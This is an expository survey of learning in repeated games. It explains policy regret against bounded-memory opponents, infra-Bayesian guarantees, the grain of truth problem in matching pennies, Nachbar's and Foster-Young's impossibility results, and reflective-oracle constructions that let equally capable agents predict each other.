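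Fixed-length trials can be made long enough if the opponent has bounded memory. When an opponent responds only to the learner's last m moves, its response no longer depends on earlier moves once the learner has repeated one move m times. Arora and colleagues use this to convert any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. The learner picks a move, repeats it for a block of rounds, and gives the algorithm only the block's average reward, as if the block were a single round.

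Against tit for tat, which remembers one round, a learner can play in blocks of ten rounds, repeating one action throughout each block. Defecting for a block after cooperating for one earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while cooperating after defecting earns 0 + 9 × 3 = 27. The first round is misleading because tit for tat is still responding to the previous block, but the average over the block favours cooperation. When the learner observes only its own rewards, its policy regret after T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). The learner therefore needs a thousand times as many rounds to divide its regret per round by ten.

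This guarantee compares the learner only with strategies that repeat a single move, which can be a weak standard. Fortnow and Whang describe opponents that, like combination locks, defect until the player enters a secret sequence of moves. A sequence of twenty moves has about a million possible combinations, and in the worst case any method must try a large share of them. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) notes that when the learner is compared with more flexible rules, efficient learning can be impossible even if the opponent's memory is bounded.

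Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, measure the learner's regret against rules that respond to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, although their external regret is high. But bounded memory no longer ensures that low regret is possible, even when the memory is only one round. A player can encode information about much earlier events in its latest move, which in effect gives it unlimited memory.

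Liu and colleagues therefore require memories to fade. If the last L rounds are held fixed, changing earlier rounds must not multiply the probability of any move by less than 1 − γ^(L+1), where γ here measures how slowly memory fades. A version of tit for tat that makes the wrong move one time in ten meets this condition with γ = 8/9. In principle, low regret is achievable if memories fade and the comparison rules don't change too fast, but the method that achieves it has to solve optimisation problems that may be intractable.

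The paper's simplest efficient method targets a weaker kind of regret, which considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time. With two players, the proof requires γ to be at most 1/8. At that value, past play can't change a player's chance of cooperating by more than about 7 percentage points, so an opponent can reward or punish far less than tit for tat does.

### Learning and teaching

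The learner may also be able to influence what its opponent learns. Powers and colleagues show this with a small game in which the learner chooses the row and its reward is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the learner 1 more than Up whatever the opponent does, so Up is dominated. But an opponent that sees the learner playing Down will learn to play Left, and the learner will get 2. If the learner keeps playing Up, the opponent will learn to play Right, and the learner will get 3.

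Suppose the opponent starts with Left and then plays its best reply to the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a learner who always plays Down earns 200, and one who always plays Up earns 1 + 99 × 3 = 298. Always playing Up still has an external regret of 100, because the learner would have earned 1 more in every round by playing Down if the opponent's moves had stayed the same.

Since no learner can do well against every opponent, Powers and colleagues ask the designer to name a target class of opponents. They then set three criteria for a two-player game, which apply after an initial period of exploration:

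- **Targeted optimality:** against an opponent in the target class, the learner's average reward is within ε of what a best reply would earn.
- **Auto-compatibility:** when the learner plays a copy of itself, no other outcome would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.
- **Safety:** against anyone else, the learner averages within ε of a floor, which is the most it could secure against a hostile opponent.

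They built algorithms that meet these criteria for opponents that choose their moves with fixed probabilities, and for adaptive opponents with bounded memory. The algorithm for fixed probabilities first signals by playing one move many times in a row and then another equally often, which an opponent with fixed probabilities is very unlikely to do by chance. Players that recognise the signal coordinate on a good joint outcome and keep checking that the others stick to it. If the others deviate, the learner falls back on the safe strategy. The exploration period grows only polynomially with the numbers of players and moves and with the precision required. The computing time per round can grow exponentially with the number of players, although a game with four players and three moves each ran for 200,000 rounds in under a second.

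The signal serves the same purpose as CliqueBot's source code comparison and has a similar weakness, since two equally capable learners from different designers may not share a signal. Unless each is in the other's target class, the criteria guarantee them only the floor. Choosing a target class is also a bet on which opponents are likely, and the criteria give no guidance on how to choose.

Even when all players can meet a criterion, some may prefer not to choose it if the others have. In the game of chicken, a learner with the safety property must eventually swerve against a driver who always goes straight, because crashing would take its payoff below its floor. An opponent who knows this can do best by always going straight. Powers and colleagues conclude that two algorithms with the safety property can never be best replies to each other in repeated chicken.

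### Guarantees over a set of environments

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) observes that if an opponent always responds to the learner's policy in the most damaging way, minimising policy regret amounts to finding the policy with the best worst case. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* extends worst-case reasoning to opponents that the learner partly understands. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will follow an action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions and leaves open which one applies. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values each action by its lowest expected reward across the set.

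Suppose the learner plays the prisoner's dilemma in blocks of ten rounds and chooses a plan for each block. One possible hypothesis is that the opponent cooperates in at least eight rounds of any block in which the learner always cooperates, and may do anything in other blocks. Under this hypothesis, always cooperating earns at least 8 × 3 = 24 and always defecting earns at least 10, so cooperating has the better worst case. The hypothesis doesn't specify which two rounds the opponent might defect in, or why. Tit for tat satisfies it, and so would many programs far too complicated for the learner to model.

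This matters when the opponent is as complex as the learner. A Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that correctly describes its opponent, while an infra-Bayesian agent only needs one that contains a true statement about it. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the learner also considers the hypothesis that the opponent cooperates in at least nine rounds, which is also true of tit for tat, the guaranteed value rises to 27.

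Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret relative to this guaranteed value. If M is a true hypothesis and M(a) is its set of distributions for action a, the regret after T decisions is

T · maxₐ min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[reward] − E[total reward received]

They take the largest value of this over every environment that fits M, including those that adapt to the learner's entire past. A learner whose regret per decision goes to zero for every hypothesis in its class will eventually average at least as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, without having to know which hypotheses are true.

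Their algorithm first forecasts the results of each action, then picks an action at random, with probabilities set so that no hypothesis close to the forecast implies a much higher reward than the agent expects to get. If a true hypothesis is far from the forecast, the resulting error helps correct the forecast. The total regret depends on how well the available actions distinguish hypotheses and how quickly the forecasts improve.

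The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money when the hypothesis is true and the forecasts conflict with it. An additional, pessimistic bettor makes money when the forecasts overestimate rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept making money would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't keep being wrong in the same way. The bound on the total forecasting error grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 19, in units where the largest possible error on one decision is 1.

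Appel and Kosoy apply this to tasks made up of T separate episodes. If each episode has H steps, S possible states and A possible actions, the regret is at most of order √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With ten steps, five states and two actions, the new bound is roughly √(25,000 T). If an episode is worth at most 1, the bound is useful only once T exceeds 25,000, and it takes 2.5 million episodes to bring the bound on regret per episode down to 0.1.

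The drawback of this approach is that the learner aims only for what it can guarantee. Appel and Kosoy chose this target because comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight can lead to regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Against grim trigger, the target can be far below what the learner could have earned. A hypothesis is true only if it holds after every possible history, and grim trigger never cooperates again after one defection. The hypothesis about eight cooperative rounds is therefore false, as is any other that predicts a reward for cooperating. This leaves a guaranteed value of only 1 per round, or 100 over 100 rounds. A learner that always defects gets 104 and so has no regret by this standard, although it could have had 300.

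The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, because it must solve a difficult optimisation problem at every decision. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows only as √T in their setting.

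## Matching pennies between two Bayesian learners

A learner can aim for more than a guaranteed minimum by forming beliefs about its opponent's whole strategy and choosing a best reply to those beliefs. This works well when the learner's hypotheses include the opponent's actual behaviour, but that condition is much harder to meet when the opponent is learning in the same way, as in matching pennies.

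In *matching pennies*, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins $1 from Bob if the sides match, and Bob wins $1 from Alice if they differ.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability and has an expected payoff of zero. The same is true if they repeat the game forever, whatever their discount factor.

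Suppose the players repeat the game forever, and neither knows the other's strategy. Each starts with a Bayesian mixture over strategies the other might be using, updates it after every round, and plays a best reply to it. Nothing in this setup requires them to play an equilibrium, so we can ask whether they will learn to.

### A grain of truth is enough

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players who best respond to their beliefs learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they put some weight, however small, on the strategy the other player actually uses. For every ε above zero, with probability one, there is a round after which the probabilities of future play are within ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

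1. Suppose Alice gives weight w to Bob's true strategy. Her probability for any sequence of moves is then at least w times its true probability, so she never rules out anything that can happen.
2. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, her updated probabilities then *merge* with the true ones. They come to agree about the entire future of the game, not just the next round. The same goes for Bob.
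3. Each player is now choosing a best reply to beliefs that are nearly right about how play will go. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody deviated. Kalai and Lehrer therefore change what each player would do in those unreached situations to what the other player expects, and this gives an approximate equilibrium with nearly the same play.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both players always cooperate, but each assigns 90% probability to the other playing grim trigger and 10% to the other always cooperating. Cooperating forever is worth 30 to Alice. Defecting is worth 14 against grim trigger and 50 against a constant cooperator, or 17.6 on average, so she cooperates, and so does Bob. Both correctly expect cooperation, and neither ever finds out that defection would go unpunished. Their strategies are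 not a Nash equilibrium, but they play exactly as two grim triggers would, and two grim triggers are a Nash equilibrium. With other beliefs they could have ended up defecting forever, since the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach.

The weight w on the truth can be tiny because the limit on Alice's extra loss grows only logarithmically in 1/w. If her forecast gives probability p to the move Bob then makes, she loses log₂(1/p) bits. A forecast of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and a certain, correct forecast loses nothing. By step 1, her total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of somebody who knew Bob's strategy from the start. If w is 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits for the whole infinite game. If Bob's strategy is also deterministic, somebody who knew it would lose nothing, so Alice can give his actual move a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times. Lowering w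 to one in a million raises the limit to only about 20 bits, but if w is zero there is no limit.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

Alice can prepare for any particular strategy by including it among her hypotheses. But Bob's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs about her, so it depends on which hypotheses he has included.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives an example in which each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives some weight to each possibility. One best reply for Alice is to start with whichever side her beliefs favour and then keep showing whatever Bob showed in round 1. Bob can do the reverse and keep showing the opposite of Alice's first move. Neither strategy is among the three that the players consider possible.

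If both players start with heads, Alice then shows heads forever and Bob shows tails forever. Bob's switch from heads to tails rules out both constant strategies, so Alice becomes certain that he is tossing a coin. Every move now seems equally good to her, so she can keep showing heads, lose $1 a round, and attribute her losses to bad luck.

Alice could add Bob's strategy to her hypotheses. After seeing tails a few times in a row, she would expect more tails and switch to tails herself. But this gives her a new strategy that Bob hasn't considered. If he adds it to his hypotheses, his best reply changes too, and Alice has to add that reply to hers. Nachbar points out that including more complicated strategies makes the best reply even more complicated.

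Including every possible strategy would end the regress, but then the players couldn't learn. For any rule that forecasts Bob's next move, Bob could have a strategy of showing heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of at most 1/2, and tails otherwise. The rule would then be off by at least 1/2 in every round. So no beliefs let Alice predict every strategy Bob might use.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) study this difficulty, known as the *grain of truth problem*, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. To solve it, we need a fairly broad class of strategies such that players who expect each other to use strategies from the class can best-reply without leaving it. A class containing only the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution, because the players are already certain of each other's strategies and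 have nothing to learn.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a slightly richer example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their class contains ordinary grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. It also contains, for each round t, a version of grim trigger that starts defecting permanently at round t even if no one has defected before then.

Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to start defecting. If γ is above 1/2 and Alice is sure that Bob will defect in round 10, she does best to defect in round 9. The class contains that strategy, and it also contains a best reply to any other beliefs she might have about which of its strategies Bob is using.

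This solution works for one known game and excludes even tit for tat. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still described the condition as challenging to satisfy for non-trivial classes.

### Predictable players and unlearnable ones

No class like this one is available in matching pennies, because the players' interests are directly opposed. Suppose Bob has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, and tails is next. Alice expects tails, so she shows tails. If Bob is good at predicting her, he shows heads, which makes her forecast wrong. Whenever both players settle on definite moves, one of them loses and would have moved differently with a correct forecast.

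In equilibrium, the players avoid this by tossing coins. A player who tosses a coin still counts as predictable, because predicting her only means getting the probabilities right. But a player who best-replies to her beliefs rarely has a reason to toss a coin. If Alice thinks Bob will show heads with probability 0.51, she expects to win 2 cents a round by showing heads and nothing by tossing a coin, so she shows heads for certain. She is willing to randomise only if her forecast is exactly 1/2, and even then she gains nothing by randomising.

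Her moves therefore usually follow a deterministic rule. Bob will exploit the rule if his beliefs allow him to learn it. Otherwise, he won't learn to predict her.

Fictitious play is an example of the second outcome. It is equivalent to a Bayesian model in which each player is sure that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. In matching pennies, both players show heads about half the time in the long run, and each comes to believe that the other's coin is fair. These frequencies match the equilibrium, but the players typically choose their moves without randomizing, so their forecasts of about 1/2 are badly wrong round after round. In some larger games even the frequencies don't settle down, and play goes through cycles that the players never notice, though an outsider could easily see them.

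### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar first turned this clash into a theorem in 1997. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised it to cover players who both randomise and choose replies that are only approximately best. Suppose that for each player there is a set of strategies that the other player takes seriously. We might want the sets and the players' beliefs to meet four conditions:

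1. *Learnability.* If both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to forecast the other's next move, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
2. *Caution and symmetry.* If a strategy is in a player's set, so are trivial variants of it, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. The other player's set contains strategies that follow the same rule with the moves relabelled.
3. *Purity.* For every strategy in a set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that it could end up imitating. More exactly, the randomising strategy always gives the deterministic one's move more than some fixed positive probability.
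4. *Consistency.* For every ε above zero, each player's set contains an ε-best reply to that player's beliefs.

In repeated matching pennies, no sets and beliefs meet all four conditions, however patient the players are. Take any deterministic strategy in Alice's set. By the second condition, Bob's set contains its *evil twin* (Nachbar's term), which predicts what Alice's strategy will do and shows the opposite side. Alice's strategy would lose every round against this twin, and by the first condition she would come to foresee these losses. She would then realise that she could do better by tossing a coin, so her strategy is not close to a best reply. Bob need not actually use the twin, because the argument is about what Alice's beliefs allow her to learn.

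A randomising strategy doesn't help, because it can be a best reply only if every deterministic strategy it might end up following is also a best reply. By the third condition, Alice's set contains one of these deterministic strategies, and it has an evil twin. So nothing in her set is close enough to a best reply, which contradicts the fourth condition.

However patient the players are, the theorem applies to games where the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed move is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can force on a player who gives the best reply. In matching pennies, these amounts are −1 and 0. Paper, scissors, stone also meets this condition, as do many games where the players want to coordinate. For example, suppose both players win if they show different sides of their pennies and lose if they show the same side. In this game, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy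 is an exact copy of it, so two players with the same deterministic strategy lose every round.

If the players are impatient enough, the theorem also covers every game where neither player has a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. This condition excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is such a move, so the grim-trigger class doesn't contradict the theorem.

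Different sets of strategies fail different conditions of the theorem. The set of all strategies isn't learnable. Sets that limit complexity, such as strategies that remember only the last few rounds, meet the second and third conditions, so if they are also learnable, their best replies must lie outside them. A set that contains only coin-tossing violates purity, as does the set of strategies that can consult a shared reflective oracle.

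Nachbar argues that we can't explain equilibrium just by assuming that players optimise and keep an open mind. To both predict and optimise, players must hold beliefs that exclude some strategies that are no harder to carry out than the ones they include. In effect, the players have to be partly coordinated before the game begins. Nachbar doesn't conclude from this that learning will fail, or even that failure is likely.

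### Small uncertainty about payoffs

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) attributes the difficulty to uncertainty about payoffs. It makes no assumptions about which strategies the players take seriously, and the players don't have to be Bayesian. In its example, they bet snacks and drinks instead of money, and neither knows how much the other likes each one.

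They start with a game between two players with directly opposed interests, in which every equilibrium gives each available move a positive probability. Before the first round, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. Each player knows the distribution of these amounts but sees only their own payoffs. The players optimise exactly, may be patient or impatient, and can base their forecasts only on observed play. If the range is small enough, then for almost every draw, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, which still allows occasional bad forecasts.

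The argument is simplest when the players care only about the current round. Suppose Alice's payoff is 1.03 for matching heads, 0.98 for matching tails, and −1 for a mismatch. She is willing to randomise only if her forecast for heads is exactly 1.98/4.01, or about 0.494. Her forecast depends only on the history of play, not on her own payoffs, because Bob doesn't know them and they reveal nothing about his. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and so at most that many possible forecasts. If her payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that any of these forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

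This is true in every round for both players, so with probability one neither ever randomises. They can't both be forecasting correctly, because whichever definite moves they make, one of them would have done better by switching.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might use threats and promises that involve no randomness. Foster and Young show that if both players forecast well, they would still have to randomise. The payoffs in each round add up to almost zero, and each player can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so if both forecast well, neither can expect to gain much. But if Alice were almost certain to show heads, Bob would foresee it and expect a real gain. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, and, as before, the payoffs that make this optimal have probability zero.

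The theorem rules out every learning rule for players who optimise exactly, but some rules may still work for players who optimise approximately. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who always play ε-best replies to their current hypothesis about the opponent, test it against recent moves, and replace it when it fails. Simple rules of this kind can lead to equilibrium in every finite game, but the players must abandon Bayesian updating whenever they discard a hypothesis. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution.

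### Stopping the regress at a fixed depth

Another approach is to limit how many levels of "I think that you think" an agent considers. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) develops this idea with *interactive POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. In the interactive version, the agent also keeps probabilities for models of the other agent, which can include the other agent's beliefs about the first agent, and so on without end. With unlimited nesting, a program can only approach the optimal actions in the limit, as with AIXI.

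Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as noise in the environment. A level-1 agent models the other as a level-0 agent or as something simpler, such as a fixed rule. A level-2 agent considers models up to level 1, and so on.

They illustrate the benefit with a game in which two agents face the same two doors. Behind one door is a tiger, with a payoff of -100, and behind the other is a prize worth 10. Listening for growls has a payoff of -1 and identifies the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so earlier growls are useless. A level-0 agent can only assume a constant chance that the other agent has opened a door. A level-1 agent can also listen for creaking doors and work out when the other agent is likely to open one, so it can choose better.

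Computation grows exponentially with depth. A level-l agent that considers at most M models at each level has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about a thousand POMDPs at level 3, and each can be very hard to solve.

Deeper reasoning about the opponent still doesn't settle matching pennies. Suppose that at level 0, Alice and Bob each think the other is slightly more likely to show heads. At every higher level, each assumes the other reasons exactly one level lower.

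| Level of both players | Alice shows | Bob shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | tails | Bob |
| 1 | tails | tails | Alice |
| 2 | tails | heads | Bob |
| 3 | heads | heads | Alice |

After level 3 the pattern repeats. At every level, both players expect to win, but one of them always loses. Nachbar makes a similar observation about fictitious play, where each player behaves as though certain of being the more sophisticated.

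Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their agents are only "boundedly optimal" and may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. The same problem arises between two level-3 agents, because neither has a level-3 model of the other. Unless one of an agent's simpler models happens to behave as the opponent does, its beliefs contain no grain of truth. Moving only Alice up to level 4 corrects her beliefs about Bob but not his beliefs about her.

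## A shared oracle that lets equal agents predict each other

For both players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth, Alice's hypotheses must include Bob's best reply to his hypotheses, and his must include her best reply to hers. An agent that models its opponent as one level below itself can't meet this condition, because its own strategy is not among those it considers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) puts all the players on the same level by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that use the same device.

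An oracle for the halting problem would not be enough to let equal agents predict each other. A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but in general it can't predict another program that also has a halting oracle.

### What the oracle must answer

A question to the oracle names a program and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program outputs either 0 or 1, and it may toss coins and consult the oracle itself. The oracle follows three rules:

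1. If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds. It chooses afresh each time, so repeating the question may bring a different answer.

The third rule deals with programs designed to contradict the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is a = 1/2, so the oracle answers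 yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time. The oracle must answer yes if asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one oracle obeys the rules for all programs at once. John Nash had used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and they used an infinite-dimensional version of the same theorem.

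The oracle needs an extra rule for programs that may never stop. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise run forever. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle picks some number q between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers as if the program output 1 with probability q. This divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so the forecast probabilities for every program sum to 1.

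A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability of another program's output without running that program. It first queries whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range of width 1/1024.

### Utility maximisers that play an equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues first applied the oracle to games with a single round. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. We write a program E that outputs 1 with probability

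(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this is the case, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. E has to run the world, including any other agents in it, but this doesn't cause an endless regress because each agent makes only one call to the oracle and then stops.

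In matching pennies, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If Bob shows heads with probability q, heads is worth q to Alice and tails is worth 1 − q. Alice's version of E then outputs 1, which stands for heads, with probability q. So Alice is in effect asking whether Bob is more likely to show heads, and Bob is asking whether Alice is more likely to show tails.

If Bob were more likely to show heads, the oracle would have to answer yes to Alice, so she would certainly show heads. It would then have to answer no to Bob, so he would certainly show tails, contradicting the assumption. The same argument rules out a bias toward tails, so Bob shows each side half the time, and so does Alice. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program contains a coin toss.

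Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask. Unlike ordinary game theory, this setup doesn't require a list of players in advance, because each agent treats the others as part of the world program.

### A class that contains its own best replies

These agents know the game and can look up each other's behaviour, so they have nothing to learn. A year later, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used the oracle for agents that start out uncertain. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later rebuilt the argument and filled a gap in it. They point out that the 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to such agents, but did not explicitly construct the class of strategies or prove that it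 meets the theorem's conditions. The 2016 paper also held that all the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

The class in the new proof consists of every strategy that some program with access to the oracle can play, including all computable strategies. A program can list the whole class, but it can't list the computable strategies alone, because no program can determine in general which programs always give an answer. The oracle completes the programs that don't always answer, so every program with access to it defines a strategy in the class.

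The class must also contain best replies. If Bob's strategy is in the class and the game is computable, Alice can estimate the value of each of her actions as precisely as she likes, because distant rewards hardly count. But she can't use estimates to recognise a tie. Two values that agree to a thousand decimal places may differ in the next one, and a program that keeps computing digits until it finds a difference will never stop if the values are equal. So Alice uses the oracle to compare the actions, as in the single-round game. With more than two actions, she compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

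The resulting strategy is optimal and belongs to the class, but it may be random when actions tie. A deterministic optimal strategy always exists, since Alice could take the first of the tied actions, but such strategies are typically outside the class.

Alice also needs beliefs that give some weight to every strategy in the class, and her best reply to those beliefs must itself be in the class. AIXI fails here because its mixture over computable worlds is not computable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why stronger oracles of the ordinary, deterministic kind don't help. Each one makes the old mixture computable but also enlarges the class, and the mixture over the larger class can't be computed even with that oracle.

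With a reflective oracle, the mixture can belong to the class it covers. Suppose the weights come from program lengths, as in AIXI. A program can approximate these weights only from below, and they add up to less than 1. Alice forecasts Bob's next move by dividing the probability of the past moves followed by that move by the probability of the past moves alone. A program can approximate the numerator from below. For the denominator, Wyeth and colleagues have the program look up its earlier forecasts by querying the oracle about the program's own code. The program never runs itself, so there is no regress, and the oracle fills in the leftover probability.

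They call the resulting strategy ζ. If a strategy in the class has weight w, then ζ gives every sequence of moves at least w times the probability that strategy does. Kalai and Lehrer's proof starts from this property.

Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that the other plays ζ, and each plays the oracle-based best reply. Both replies are in the class, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that in any computable repeated game where the players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, they learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, two very impatient players therefore end up choosing heads or tails with roughly equal probability, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

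### Thompson sampling when the game is unknown

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two players of matching pennies who see only their own rewards, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and don't know they have an opponent. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads. She averages 2/3 and he averages 1/3, although either could average 1 by changing strategy. Neither changes because both have dogmatic priors, under which any departure from their routine probably leads to reward 0 forever. Both players give positive weight to the true environment but never try the actions that would reveal it.

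Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, makes the agent run such experiments. The version that Wyeth and colleagues use repeats three steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis about the world at random, with the probability that the agent's current beliefs give it.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis, as if it were certainly true, until the rewards still to come make up only a fraction ε of those that were to come at the start of the step. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 1%, this takes 44 turns.
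3. Update the beliefs on everything observed, reduce ε, and go back to the first step.

The long stretches matter because some plans yield reward only at the end. An agent that drew a new hypothesis every turn might never reach the end of a corridor with no reward along the way.

The dogmatic prior in the earlier example gives a weight of 0.909 to the world that punishes deviation and 0.091 to the ordinary mixture. With this prior, a Bayes-optimal agent obeys forever. A Thompson sampler draws an environment from the ordinary mixture about one time in eleven, and acts optimally for that environment until it draws again. If acting optimally means deviating, the first reward above zero afterwards rules out the world that punishes deviation.

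Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, so a player who uses it over all worlds that a program with the oracle can produce is almost certain, in the long run, to play an ε-best reply to the others' strategies. The player treats the others as part of the world, so it doesn't have to know the game, the number of opponents, or even that there are any. If everyone does this in a computable game, the group approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium. A program with the oracle can also produce these strategies, provided that the weights on the worlds add up to exactly 1 and such a program can estimate them to any precision. The program-length weights add up to less than 1, so they don't qualify as they stand.

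This equilibrium does not rule out bad outcomes. If Alice's experiments set off grim trigger, defecting forever becomes her best reply, and this result still satisfies the theorem. The players' plans for histories they never reach may also be poor.

### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

The class meets three of the four conditions in Nachbar's theorem but fails purity, which requires a deterministic counterpart for every strategy that randomises.

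Wyeth and colleagues demonstrate this with a strategy for a game with two moves. They number all the programs. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle for the move program t is more likely to make after the current history, then makes the other move. If program t is deterministic, the strategy's move in round t always differs from program t's, so no deterministic program can match the strategy in every round. The strategy is also one of the numbered programs, say program k. In round k it queries the oracle about its own move and makes the opposite one, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin toss.

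Every deterministic strategy in the class still has an "evil twin", as in Nachbar's proof, that beats it in every round of matching pennies. But the best replies in the class are not deterministic, because they rely on the oracle to break ties.

The answer to Foster and Young's theorem is different, because that theorem depends on randomly perturbed payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their own result covers only payoffs that programs can produce. There are only countably many such payoffs, so a draw from a continuous range misses all of them with probability one. The two theorems therefore apply to different games and don't conflict.

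For the payoffs the new result covers, a player's forecast can land exactly on the point of indifference because it averages over all programs, including those that may never stop. The oracle determines how to complete these programs, which gives it enough influence over the average to make the two actions exactly equal in value. In Foster and Young's setting, only past play can affect a forecast.

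*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gets around Nachbar's theorem in another way, aimed at language-model agents. Its players update their beliefs about each other as Bayesians but learn to best-reply only in the long run, rather than perfectly after every possible history. Under what the paper calls mild conditions, their play becomes a Nash equilibrium along the path the game actually takes.

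### One oracle for everybody

All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. Two reflective oracles can disagree about a program that runs forever and outputs nothing. One may answer as if the program output 1 with probability 0.2, and the other as if the probability were 0.9. Wyeth and colleagues note that every strategy is playable with some reflective oracle. So if Bob's oracle differs from Alice's, he may play a strategy to which her beliefs give no weight, and the proof of convergence fails.

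Nachbar concluded that learners have to be partly coordinated before the game begins, and here the shared oracle provides that coordination. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. They are also interested in the extent to which the grain of truth problem has solutions unlike this one.

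The assumption matters less when the opponent doesn't use an oracle. The class contains every computable strategy whichever oracle Alice has, so she can still learn to predict such an opponent.

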